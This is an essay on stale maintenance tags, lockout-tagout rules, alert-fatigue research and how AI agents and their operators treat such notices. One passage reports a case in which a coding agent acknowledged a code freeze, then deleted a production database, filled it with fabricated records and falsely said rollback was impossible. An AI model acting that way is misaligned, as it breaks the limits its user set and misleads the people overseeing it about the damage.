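# Stale Maintenance Tags and Whether Operators and AI Agents Still Heed Them

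## What maintenance tags are and how they outlive the work

A maintenance tag is a notice that people are working on something and that others should keep off. Suppose an engineer finds a fault in a company's customer database. Before starting the repair, she labels the database "under repair - do not restart" in the cloud provider's console. She finishes in two hours, tests the database, and forgets to remove the label. Seven months later the database stops responding, and the company assigns an agent (a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell or a cloud interface, with little step-by-step supervision) to restore it. A restart would probably fix the problem, but the agent finds the label when it lists the database's details and can't tell from it whether the repair is still under way.

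Her label is a stale tag, meaning one that is still in place after its work has ended. A live tag is one whose work is still going on or whose reason still holds. The two look the same on the screen. People disagree about whether stale tags like hers teach operators (the people who run systems or supervise agents) and AI agents to ignore notices that are still true. They also disagree about how much the usual remedies of expiry dates, named owners and automatic clean-up help.

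The practice is older than software. Factories call it lockout-tagout, and OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, sets out the steps in *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*. Before repairing a machine, a worker shuts it down and cuts off its energy at a circuit breaker, disconnect switch or valve. The worker padlocks that control in the off position and hangs a tag on it with their name and a warning such as "Do Not Start". The worker then releases any energy still stored in the machine and checks that it is de-energized before starting the repair. Afterwards, the worker makes sure that everyone is clear, removes the lock and tag (the law has rules on who else may do so) and tells the people who use the machine that they have been removed.

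A padlock on a breaker stops anyone from closing it, whatever they believe about the repair. A tag only gives information, so it depends on the person who reads it. OSHA requires employers who use tags without locks to teach workers that a tag provides no physical restraint and may create a false sense of security. If a switch can take a lock, the employer must use one or show that the tags protect just as well, for instance by also taking the handle off a valve. OSHA told its inspectors in *29 CFR 1910.147, the Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (1990) that locks are the surer and preferred method.

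Padlocks and tags also have different effects when someone forgets to remove them. The next person who needs the machine has to deal with a forgotten padlock, either by finding its owner or by cutting it off. If there is only a forgotten tag, that person can read it, ignore it and throw the switch, and the tag may well stay there for the next reader too.

### Tags in software and what an agent sees of them

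Software teams put up notices of the same sort, mostly without the padlock.

| Tag | When an agent reads it | Does it block? |
|---|---|---|
| Status banner on a web page or console | Only if one of its tools fetches the page | No |
| Change ticket, the record of a planned piece of work and its approval | Only if it can query the ticket system | Only where deployment software checks the ticket |
| Label or annotation on a cloud resource | When it runs a command that returns the resource's labels or annotations | A label does, if an access policy refers to it |
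| Change-freeze notice, usually a chat message or an email | Only if someone repeats it in the prompt or a tool returns it | Only where deployment software rejects changes during the freeze |
| "Do not touch" comment in code or a settings file | When it opens that part of the file | No |

An engineer picks up many of these without trying, from a pinned message or from a colleague at lunch. An agent reads only its standing instructions, the user's messages and the output of its tools, as Pan (2026) points out in *The Agent That Scheduled Itself Into the Maintenance Window*. It does not see a freeze that a manager announced by email. Copying the freeze into the agent's instructions helps only for a while, because the freeze may end, or a new one begin, before the agent reaches its tenth command. The copy is then out of date, even if someone keeps the original current. Comments in code are the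 exception in the table, because a coding agent already reads files and needs no special tool to see them.

Cloud labels can work either way. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls all such labels "tags", and many of them just record which project pays for a machine. According to AWS's *Tagging Amazon RDS resources*, the manual page for its hosted databases, AWS attaches no meaning to a label and treats it purely as a string of characters. A label consists of a key and an optional value. It has no separate field for an author, a date or an end, so the engineer's label held that information only if she typed it in. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, has a similar but looser feature. According to Kubernetes' *Annotations*, users can attach arbitrary notes to an object, short or long, which other programs can retrieve.

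An administrator can enforce a label with an access policy. AWS's *Specifying conditions* has sample policies that allow or deny database actions based on a label's value, and an explicit denial overrides any permission granted elsewhere. Under a policy like that, the engineer's outdated label would have blocked the agent's restart seven months after the repair.

For laboratory instruments, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) also distinguishes informing from preventing. Written instructions can describe a limit to an agent, but the model may misread or misapply them. The paper therefore recommends a single lock, like the padlock on the breaker, that covers every route for changing an instrument's state. The lock should sit as close as possible to the point that agents, people at a screen and automatic scripts all share. This recommendation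 is not based on a trial.

### Four routes to a stale tag

The simplest way a maintenance tag outlives the work is that the engineer finishes and doesn't clear it. In *Automating the Removal of Obsolete TODO Comments*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2021) describe the same thing in TODO comments, the notes programmers leave in code about work still to do. They call a comment obsolete when someone has done the task but left the comment, and they attribute this to time pressure and carelessness. It happens in experienced teams too. In Google's clusterfuzz project, a programmer left a comment to remove an item from a piece of code once a refactoring was complete. Someone removed the item, but the comment was still there more than a year later, when the researchers reported it.

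Abandoned work can leave a tag whose wording is false but whose reason still holds. Suppose a team starts moving a database to new disks, loses its budget halfway and turns to something else, leaving the change ticket "in progress". Nobody is working on the database any more, but if the half-moved data makes a restart dangerous, the tag is still live. It can also be hard to tell abandoned work from slow work from outside. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, studied feature flags, switches that let a team ship an unfinished feature turned off and that the team means to delete later. One Kubernetes flag had stayed in alpha, the earliest stage of release, for 2,353 days.

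When the person who wrote a tag leaves or changes teams, the team may lose track of what the tag was for unless the comment explains it. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?*, examined 2,863 TODO comments from 53 popular Java projects and judged nearly half of them to be of low quality. One example is "TODO reenable after the upgrade", which is clear only to someone who remembers which upgrade. Developers had deleted 29.2% of the low-quality comments without doing the task, against 5.9% of the good ones. Perhaps people delete comments they cannot interpret, but some of the low-quality comments were stubs that programming tools had inserted automatically, and those are easy to delete for other reasons.

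Finally, some labels are written with no end date. An administrator marks a server "do not upgrade" because the billing program needs an old library. Two years later the company retires the billing program, but nothing reminds anyone to remove the label. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar case, the comments programmers add to silence warnings from a code-checking program. For example, a programmer silences a warning about a badly formed name, and the comment remains after a colleague corrects the name. Hu and colleagues found six leftover comments that had stopped silencing anything and later hid new warnings that no one had meant to silence.

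Copying spreads stale tags further. When someone restores an AWS database from a snapshot in the same account without specifying new tags, AWS gives the restored database the tags from when the snapshot was taken. If the engineer's company had taken a snapshot during those two hours, every database it later restored that way would be marked as under repair, though nobody had ever repaired it. Instruction files, which coding agents read at the start of a session, go out of date in much the same ways.

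### Counts of leftover markers

Researchers have counted leftover maintenance tags mainly in source code, because open-source projects publish their whole history. Companies keep their change tickets, banners and cloud labels private, and comparable counts of these are hard to find.

For feature flags, Tërnava found that Kubernetes developers added 603 in about eight and a half years and removed 448, leaving 155. Three bulk edits of the file, two of them to put flags in alphabetical order, inflate the counts of added and removed flags but don't affect the difference. Developers of GitLab, a platform for building software, added 3,442 flags in five years and removed 3,038. Half of the Kubernetes flags last at least 734 days and half of GitLab's at least 185, which in each case is about six of the project's release cycles. Developers therefore remove most flags eventually, but 8 in Kubernetes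 and 25 in GitLab, roughly one in twenty of those now active, are worrying because they have already outlived every flag that was removed.

TODO comments fare worse. In the sample of Wang and colleagues, developers had done the task in 14.5% of cases and deleted the comment without doing the task in another 17.5%, while the other 68% of comments were still in the code. The build-up is steepest in security monitoring, where analysts add exceptions to an alert rule so that it stops firing on harmless activity. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) counted 1,642 exceptions added and 304 withdrawn over nine years in one large public collection of rules. They estimate that 86.7% of exceptions are still in force after three years. They observe that someone is given the task of adding an exception when the false alerts appear, but no one is given the task of removing it.

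These figures measure age, but an old marker is not necessarily stale. A two-year-old flag may still serve its purpose, and a TODO comment is live if nobody has done its task. The live share, the fraction of displayed tags that are live, matters more to a reader. Two studies come close to measuring it, because they checked each marker against its reason. Hu and colleagues found that 50.8% of the silencing comments in ten Python projects no longer affected any warning, so the live share was about half.

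The other study, *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt* (2020), covers comments in ten Java projects that mark work as on hold until a particular issue, such as a bug report, is closed. Of 40 such comments still in the code, 10 referred to an issue that developers had already fixed. At most 75% were therefore still live, since that figure would include any comment tied to an issue that developers had closed as "won't fix". Developers removed around 53% of the comments on the day the issue closed, while 13% stayed for more than a year, but these percentages seem to be based on only the 30 comments that developers removed after the issue had closed.

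Both samples come from well-known open-source projects, and neither consists of notices telling others to leave something alone, so they are at best a rough guide to what an agent would find in a company's cloud console.

### Two errors

A person or an agent who meets a tag of unknown status can go wrong in two ways.

One error is to ignore a live tag. Pan recounts a July 2025 case on Replit, a platform for writing software, in which a user declared a freeze on code and actions. The platform's coding agent acknowledged the freeze but later deleted the production database. It then filled the database with 4,000 made-up records and at first told the user that a rollback was impossible.

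The opposite error is to obey a stale tag. In the opening case, the agent reads the label, leaves the database down and messages the engineer, who is asleep. If she answers six hours later, the company has lost six hours of orders, even though the repair ended seven months earlier. In code, a stale tag can also prompt needless changes. Gao and colleagues imagine a developer who mistakes a finished TODO for a pending one, starts the task again in code he does not know well, and introduces a bug.

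Ignoring a live tag tends to cause immediate, visible damage, while obeying stale tags causes small delays and missed upgrades that rarely get an incident report.

Whether it is better to obey or ignore tags depends on the share that are live (*p*), the harm from ignoring a live tag (*L*) and the harm from obeying a stale one (*S*). Ignoring every tag causes an average harm of *p* × *L* per tag, and obeying every tag causes (1 − *p*) × *S*, so obeying is better when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *S*. If a wrecked database is 100 times as bad as a night's outage, obeying is better as long as more than about one tag in a hundred is live. If the two errors are equally harmful, obeying is better only when more than half the tags are live, and the silencing comments that Hu and colleagues studied would fall just short of that. The calculation leaves out a third choice, which is to spend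 ten minutes finding out whether the tag is live, but that requires someone to ask or a record to check.

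## The view that stale tags teach people to ignore live ones

Suppose the engineer's company never removes old tags from its console. A new operator comes across ten databases marked "under repair" in his first few months. He messages the owners of the first three, and each replies that the repair ended long ago. He restarts the fourth without asking, and nothing goes wrong. By the time he reaches the tenth, which is still being repaired, he has stopped reading the tags.

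People who hold this view argue that a tag, unlike a padlock, works only if its readers believe it, and that their belief depends on how often earlier tags were true. A stale tag therefore lowers trust in every tag that looks like it, including those on other databases. An engineer who forgets to remove her label saves a few seconds but harms whoever next relies on a label to protect unfinished work. If that is right, telling operators to respect tags will do little good while most of the tags they see are false.

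Stale tags can lead an operator to ignore live ones only if he finds out that they are stale, applies that lesson to other tags, and has no better way of telling whether work is going on.

An operator learns how often tags are stale only from the ones he checks or ignores. If he obeys a stale tag and moves on, he never discovers that it was stale. If he ignores a live tag and nothing visibly goes wrong, he will probably count it as stale. Suppose 20% of tags are live and ignoring a live one causes visible trouble half the time. An operator who ignores every tag sees trouble from only 10% of them, so he ends up trusting tags less than he should.

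### How the live share falls

Suppose a team puts up *r* tags a day. The work behind each tag lasts *W* days on average, and the team clears the tag *D* days after the work ends. A tag is then live for *W* days and on display for *W* + *D* days. Once the numbers have settled down, there are *r* × *W* live tags on any given day among *r* × (*W* + *D*) on display, so:

live share = *W* / (*W* + *D*)

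With two days of work and eight days of lag, the live share is 2/10, or 20%. A team that puts up twice as many tags has twice as many notices on its screens but the same live share.

Short jobs have the lowest live share. If a label stays up for one extra day after a two-hour repair, it is live for 2 of the 26 hours it is up, or about 8%. With the same one-day lag, the live share for a month-long migration is about 97%.

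*D* is an average, so a few forgotten tags can outweigh many that people clear promptly. Among the "on hold" comments in Java projects, the 13% that stayed for more than a year were alone enough to raise the average lag to at least 47 days.

If some tags are never cleared, the live share doesn't settle at all. Let *q* be the fraction that nobody ever clears and *T* the number of days since the team began using tags. The forgotten ones pile up to *r* × *q* × *T*, and the share becomes:

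live share = *W* / ((1 − *q*) × (*W* + *D*) + *q* × *T*)

If the work and lag still take two and eight days, but the team permanently forgets one tag in twenty, the share of tags that are live is about 7% after one year and 2% after five. It keeps falling towards zero.

In the earlier example of the wrecked database, the break-even point was about 1%, so even 2% would justify obeying the tag. The claim that stale tags destroy the authority of live ones is therefore about how people behave, and has to be tested by studying people.

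### Distrust, habituation and clutter

"Warning fatigue" usually means responding less to warnings after many that were false, repeated or irrelevant. The term covers three different effects, and the view in this section strictly depends only on the effect of false warnings.

| Effect | Cause | Would it happen if every tag were live? | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | Earlier warnings were false | No | Clear stale tags sooner |
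| Habituation | The same warning appears again and again | Yes | Show it less often or change how it looks |
| Clutter | Many notices compete for attention | Yes | Show fewer notices, with the important ones first |

A stale tag can contribute to all of these effects because it is false, people see it every day, and it takes up space on the screen. But a company that cleared its stale tags and then put up many live ones would still have habituation and clutter, so it matters which effect a study measured.

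### Distrust after false alarms

Psychologists call learned distrust the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book on the effect, *Cry Wolf*, is based on experiments in which he warned volunteers of an electric shock and then cancelled the shock. They showed less fear when he warned them again.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton later measured the effect in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995). They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms also varied in urgency, from a green light with a mild sound to a red light with an urgent one. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered all of them or none.

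This is the best support for the view, since it ties how much people heed a warning directly to how often warnings are true. It also suggests that people respond in a harmful way when few tags are live. Suppose 20% of tags are live, the reader cannot tell which, and ignoring a live tag is 100 times as harmful as obeying a stale one. If obeying one stale tag does 1 unit of harm, obeying every tag does an average of 0.8 units per tag, and ignoring every tag does 20. A reader who matches the live share by obeying a random fifth of the tags ignores four-fifths of the live ones. The average harm is then about 16 units per tag, twenty times that of obeying every tag.

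Matching never beats the better of the two simple policies, because it is a mixture of them. If operators do match, raising the share of live tags helps in two ways, because fewer tags are stale and operators obey more of the live ones.

However, students answering alarms may not behave like operators reading tags. An alarm calls for action, so someone who is busy can ignore it by carrying on with other work. To ignore a tag, an operator has to type the restart command it warns against, and he may have to explain that later. That could make people more careful with tags than with alarms. On the other hand, the operator came to the database to finish a job and the tag is in his way, so he may be more inclined to ignore it.

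A stale tag also differs from a false alarm in that it was correct when the engineer put it up. An operator who understands this may learn to distrust only old tags and still believe one from this morning, if it is dated.

### Habituation when the warnings are true

Repetition can weaken people's response to warnings even if none of the warnings are false. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured this in two ways in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*.

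They first scanned 15 people's brains at the same time each day for five days while showing them pictures of computer security warnings and ordinary software. Each warning appeared four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed, for instance by turning red or jiggling. Activity in the parts of the brain that process images fell with each repetition, and people's eyes rested on fewer points of the picture. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the loss. People looked at an average of 9.1 points per picture on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. The decline was smaller for the warnings that changed. A scanner study quoted in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* had found that visual processing dropped steeply at only the second showing.

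People in a scanner make no decision about a warning except to rate its severity, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment. They asked 102 students to install and review three apps each weekday on their own Android phones, using an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started, and they knew they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps.

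Students rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% after three weeks. The rate fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, which is few by the standards of a busy operations team.

The researchers had checked that the apps were safe, so a student who installed a "risky" one presumably came to no harm and may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter, which would be learned distrust. But distrust doesn't explain the 21-point gap between the two groups well, because both groups worked under the same rules with the same harmless apps, and only the look of the warnings differed. Habituation probably accounts for most of that gap. The 11-point fall in the group with changing warnings could be due to distrust, habituation, boredom or some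 of each.

This evidence supports the prediction that operators will stop heeding a maintenance label they see every day, but it suggests that they would do so even if the label were always true. Cloud labels vary about as little as a warning can, since each is a line of plain text in the same font as the billing code above it. Operators might therefore come to ignore a long-running "do not restart" label that is still live.

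### Repeated alerts in clinics

Doctors' software produces more alerts than most console users will ever see, and it records every response. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers three and a half years of these records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. The system showed them about 1.27 million reminders (for example, to give a vaccine or order a test) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted about one reminder in five and almost none of the drug warnings.

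The researchers tested two explanations against each other. One was overload, in which clinicians get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other was desensitization, their word for habituation, which predicts that clinicians respond well to a new reminder at first and less well over the following months.

The evidence fit the overload explanation better. Clinicians who received one more reminder per patient visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder about the same patient within a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

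To test for desensitization, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders. Only the response to a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65 peaked early and then fell, and the researchers think this happened because patients who came in later had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, and clinicians who already received thousands a year may have been paying so little attention that it could hardly fall further. In an earlier randomised study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

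The researchers used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they could not check more than a million alerts by hand. Clinicians may reasonably learn to skip reminders if a quarter of them contain nothing new, but dismissing reminders could also cause some of the repeats. A clinician who dismisses a vaccine reminder leaves the patient unvaccinated, and the system may well show it again at the next visit, so clinicians who accept few reminders would receive more repeats. The study compares clinicians with one another and cannot rule this out, so the figure on repeats may not measure distrust alone.

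A better test is to remove bad alerts and see whether people respond more often to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before it retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterward. The drop is consistent with the view, but pharmacists may not have changed how they respond. If they overrode nearly all of the retired alerts, removing those alerts would lower the overall override rate even if they treated the remaining ones the same way. Showing restored trust would require comparing responses to the same useful alerts before and after the clean-up.

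Other hospital research mostly points to harm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects and 14 reported positive ones. In some hospitals, staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and in some they switched the alarms off.

One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that staff did not rely on them. An operator who has given up on tags entirely may also not be bothered by them, so surveying people about whether they are tired of notices could miss the worst cases.

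### Where false alarms seem to do little harm

Evidence from air traffic control counts against this view. Controllers' software raises a conflict alert when it calculates that two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 alerts and found that 47% were false. Yet centres with more false alerts had no more missed or late responses to true ones, and no more cases in which aircraft came too close. If controllers had behaved like the students studied by Bliss and colleagues, they would have answered only about half of the alerts.

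The likely reason is that controllers were already watching the aircraft. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert went off. A controller who turns an aircraft away because he has seen the conflict on radar will appear to respond well to true alerts, whether or not he trusts them. The finding therefore shows that people can cope with a poor alarm if they have a better source of information, but it doesn't show what would happen if the alarm were all they had.

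Laboratory studies fit this explanation. People who can check whether an alarm is valid show much less of the cry-wolf effect, even when checking takes some effort, although their workload from other tasks also matters. An operator who can look up the repair ticket or see who is logged in to the database is in a similar position to the controller, while one who has only the label is closer to the students.

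There may also be a share of real alerts below which no one can keep responding. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers eleven months of conflict alerts in West African airspace, where 313 out of 315 were false. Fewer than 1% were real, against 53% in the American data. The study examines how common the false alerts were and what caused them, so it doesn't settle whether those controllers had stopped heeding alerts.

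About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and studies of their effects conflict. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, estimated that a tornado would kill between 12% and 29% more people in an area where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter.

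Deaths are a more reliable measure than people's survey answers about their own behaviour, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect deaths, such as their housing. The survey also found that people's beliefs about how often warnings were false had no relation to the actual rate where they lived. If residents don't know how many warnings were false, they can hardly have learned much from the false ones. Most people hear a siren, see no tornado and never learn whether one touched down ten miles away. Operators who obey a tag and then forget it may likewise never learn whether it was stale.

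The closest everyday equivalent of a stale tag is a "Road work ahead" sign with a reduced speed limit where drivers find no workers, machines or hole. The US national manual on traffic signs requires crews to remove or cover roadwork signs that no longer apply, even when work has stopped only for a short time.

Drivers who speed past an empty site are still poor evidence of learned distrust, because they can see that no one is working. A better test would measure how fast they drive after passing several empty sites, when they reach one where a bend hides the workers. An empty site may also still need its sign, for example because the fresh surface has a sharp edge. A driver who looks only for workers would think the sign was stale, and an operator might make the same mistake about a tag on the half-moved database in the abandoned migration.

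### Two cases of hidden information

People often cite accident reports as evidence that too many notices are dangerous. The best-documented case is a near-collision at San Francisco, which the US National Transportation Safety Board describes in *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018).

Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus with 140 people on board had clearance to land on the right-hand of two parallel runways. The airport had closed the left-hand runway at 11 p.m. for construction and turned off its lights. The pilots expected to see two lit runways, so they mistook the open runway for the left-hand one and lined up with the taxiway beside it, where four airliners were waiting to take off. They passed over the first airliner at about 100 feet and descended to about 60 feet before climbing away over the second.

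The airline had told the pilots about the closure twice. The notice was on page 8 of a 27-page briefing package, partly in bold type and marked as new in red. It appeared again during the flight in a 14-line message in all capitals, starting at the end of the eighth line. The first officer could not remember seeing it in either place. The captain said he had seen it and that they had discussed it at the gate but made little of it because he expected to land before the runway closed.

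According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the pilots mistook the taxiway for the runway because they had reviewed the notices ineffectively and did not know about the closure. Contributing factors included the airline's poor presentation of the notices, fatigue (the captain had been awake for more than 19 hours), and the pilots' failure to tune a radio aid that would have shown them they were not lined up with the runway. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, blamed a system that lists every notice that could matter and leaves pilots to search through dozens of irrelevant ones.

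The closure notice was live, recent and correct, but it was hard to find and easy to forget, which is a problem of clutter rather than staleness. Aviation has a backlog of old notices that lengthen the lists, but current notices can also be irrelevant, such as one about a crane on the far side of the airport. The captain's account suggests he believed the closure notice and misjudged when he would arrive. The pilots did not tell investigators that they had stopped believing notices because earlier ones were false.

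The other case involves an actual maintenance tag. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor's core melted in the accident that followed. Emergency pumps started, but valves that should have been open were closed, possibly since a test two days earlier, and blocked their water. Lights on the control panel showed the positions of these valves, but tags marking out-of-service equipment also hung on the panel, and operators testified that one tag had covered one of the valve lights.

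The story is true but incomplete, because the operators also missed the light for the valve on the second line, even though no tag covered it. They found the closed valves after about eight minutes. The delay added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome. The control room was already confusing, and a shift supervisor testified that he had never known fewer than 52 alarms to be lit there.

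The tag at Three Mile Island did harm by covering an indicator light. Whether anyone read or believed it made no difference, and it would have hidden the light just as well if the work it referred to had been under way that morning. The 52 lit alarms may have taught the operators to distrust alarms, but their number alone can't establish that. Like the Air Canada flight, the case is good evidence that clutter does harm, but it doesn't prove learned distrust.

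### Operators who approve an agent's actions

Operators who supervise agents face a newer kind of warning. Many coding agents ask for permission before running a command or editing a file. An operator who answers a hundred such prompts a day may start approving them without reading.

*Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

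The rise in interruptions suggests that some of the change is a sensible shift from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, since people who had simply stopped paying attention would probably not interrupt more often. Still, the users who stayed long enough to become experienced may have differed from the start, and an interruption may only mean that the agent had misunderstood the task.

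We can learn little from the 93% approval rate alone. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfectly careful operator approves 99% of prompts, and a careless one who approves everything reaches 100%. To tell them apart, we would need to know how many of the harmful requests each refused. Vance and colleagues could measure this in their app store because they had planted the risky permissions themselves. A company could do the same by adding a few simulated harmful requests to an operator's day and checking whether he catches fewer in the afternoon than in the morning, or fewer in his third month than in his first.

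An operator may also never see the maintenance tag. Suppose the agent in the opening example reads the "under repair" label, decides that it is probably old and asks the operator for permission to restart the database. If the prompt shows only the restart command, the operator can read it carefully and still approve it without knowing about the label.

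## The view that every tag holds until it is properly cleared

On this view, a tag holds until its author, or someone with the authority to stand in for her, has checked that it no longer applies and taken it down. A tag's age is never a reason to act against it, because a reader cannot tell a stale tag from a live one. Suppose the approval prompt does show the label and the date the engineer wrote it, seven months ago. The operator may well conclude that nobody spends seven months repairing a database, but he still shouldn't approve the restart.

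People who hold this view can accept that most tags are stale. They see that as a reason to clear tags, and think a reader who ignores one is guessing about work he can't see. The tag on the half-moved database, whose team lost its budget, could be two years old and still correct.

### The US workplace rule

The most detailed version of this view is OSHA's lockout-tagout rule in the US, 29 CFR 1910.147. It defines a tagout device as a warning that equipment "may not be operated until the tagout device is removed". The ban therefore lasts until someone removes the tag, even if the work ended long before. Employers who use tags must teach workers never to bypass or ignore a tag, or remove it without authorization from the person responsible for it.

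The required warning about a false sense of security matters most to the person doing the repair, who may trust a tag to keep other people from touching the switch. The repairer has to remember that a tag cannot physically stop anyone, even though everyone else has to treat it as a lock.

Age makes no difference under the rule. When a safety consultant asked how long a lock may stay on a machine that is waiting for a part, OSHA (2025) replied that it sets no maximum. He also described an electrician who locks a switch off, disconnects a machine's cables and leaves the lock on the switch indefinitely after the machine is removed. OSHA accepted this because the lock still controls electrical energy. A passer-by who saw no machine or worker would probably take the lock for a leftover. The letter is about locks, but a tag on the same switch would be just as easy to misread.

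### When the author is absent

Normally, only the worker who put on a lock or tag may take it off. If that worker is not available, someone else may remove it by following a procedure in which each step guards against a different accident.

Before anyone is absent, the employer must write a specific removal procedure, train people to use it and be able to show that it is as safe as removal by the worker himself. This prevents a supervisor from improvising because he wants the machine back. The removal must also take place under the employer's direction, so the person who needs the machine can't decide on his own that the tag is old.

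The employer then verifies that the worker is not at the facility, because he could be inside the machine, where nobody at the switch can see him. Next, the employer makes all reasonable efforts to contact him and tell him that his device has been removed. The employer doesn't need his consent, but if he is reached, he can mention that he left a guard off or that a colleague took over.

Finally, the employer must make sure that the worker who placed the tag knows it has been removed before he resumes work at the facility. Otherwise he may come back the next morning, think the machine is still off, and reach into it. The ordinary checks before a restart also apply, including a check for stray tools and missing parts.

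OSHA interpreted the exception more strictly in the preamble to its *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989). It limited removal by someone else to true emergencies and ruled out convenience or "simple unavailability" as grounds. It also stated the presumption behind the whole view, that if a device is attached, its owner is working on the equipment and is in danger.

Most of this applies to the engineer's database, but the check on her whereabouts does not. A worker who is at home is not inside the machine, but the database may still be half repaired when the engineer is at home, and a restart could still damage it. A software version of the procedure would have to include a check of the database itself, much as the factory procedure includes a check that the machine's parts are intact.

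### The 1989 dispute over tags and locks

Whether to require locks was the most contested issue when OSHA wrote the rule. Many commenters considered locks the only acceptable method. They argued that careless workers can easily bypass tags, that reckless workers will ignore them, and that tags get lost or damaged. Some claimed that accidents were more common with tags alone than with no safeguard. Several feared that allowing tags freely would undo protections that unions had negotiated. The United Auto Workers described the car industry's practice of "one person, one lock, one key".

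Employers were divided over tags. Monsanto, a chemical company, relied mainly on locks and reserved tags for low-hazard jobs. The defenders of tags were companies that already used them, including electric utilities and chemical plants. One company reported that its employees had worked more than 488 million hours between January 1980 and September 1988 with 130 lost-time accidents, only one of which was even marginally related to tags. The company punished anyone who violated a tag. Its record suggests that a large workforce can obey tags for years, but we don't know how those workers would have behaved if most of the tags had been stale.

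The accident evidence mostly concerned people who had used neither locks nor tags. In a government survey of 833 workers injured while servicing equipment, 653 had not turned it off first. Among 176 whose equipment was off, 91 were hurt because someone, sometimes the injured worker, switched it on by accident or without knowing about the work. Two workers were hurt despite using a lock. One lock was on the wrong power line, and in the other case someone had spliced in a second line beyond the lock.

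The United Auto Workers submitted details of 72 deaths among its members since 1973, and reported inadequate procedures in 50 cases and inadequate training in 49. OSHA took this as evidence that the choice between locks and tags was only part of the problem. A draft study of 339 accidents in Ohio looked more relevant because it covered firms that used tags. But it did not establish whether workers were using tags when the accidents happened, and OSHA drew no firm conclusions from it.

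In the end OSHA preferred locks but allowed tags, on the terms described earlier, and required new equipment to accept locks. It estimated that 90% of electrical disconnects and about two-thirds of valves could already take a lock. It also found that companies with successful tag programs shared detailed procedures, extensive training, regular reinforcement and discipline, which it thought was the most critical.

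OSHA paid little attention to leftover tags. It did consider a worker who finishes a job and forgets to remove his lock, and gave this as one reason for putting names on devices. His colleagues can then find him and have him complete the procedure, or otherwise search the area in case he is still in the machine. OSHA also barred companies from using lockout and tagout devices for other purposes, because workers might stop seeing them as a command to leave the equipment off. It heard that some jobs need hundreds of devices and that attaching them can take a day or more, but it treated this as a burden on the crew and did not consider whether workers would take each tag less seriously when there were so many.

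A later letter comes closer to the argument about learned distrust. It concerned a company that hung tags on its locks to confirm that someone had checked them. OSHA (2002) warned that if flimsy tags kept falling off, a worker who knew this might see a lock with no tag and wrongly assume that someone had checked it. The worker would have learned to ignore a missing tag, and an operator surrounded by stale tags might similarly learn to ignore a tag that is present.

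### When acting against a tag pays

The earlier comparison of the two errors can also be written as a threshold for acting against a tag. Let *p* be the probability that the tag is live, *C* the harm from acting if it is, and *B* the benefit of acting if it is stale. Acting pays on average only when:

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose a restart would save an hour of work if the tag is stale but require 200 hours of recovery if it is live. The operator should then obey the tag if the chance that it is live is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. If 20% of tags are live, restarting loses an average of about 39 hours per tag, so the operator should obey even though most tags are stale. The team in the previous section that permanently forgets one tag in twenty would have to keep doing so for about 21 years before fewer than 0.5% of its tags were live.

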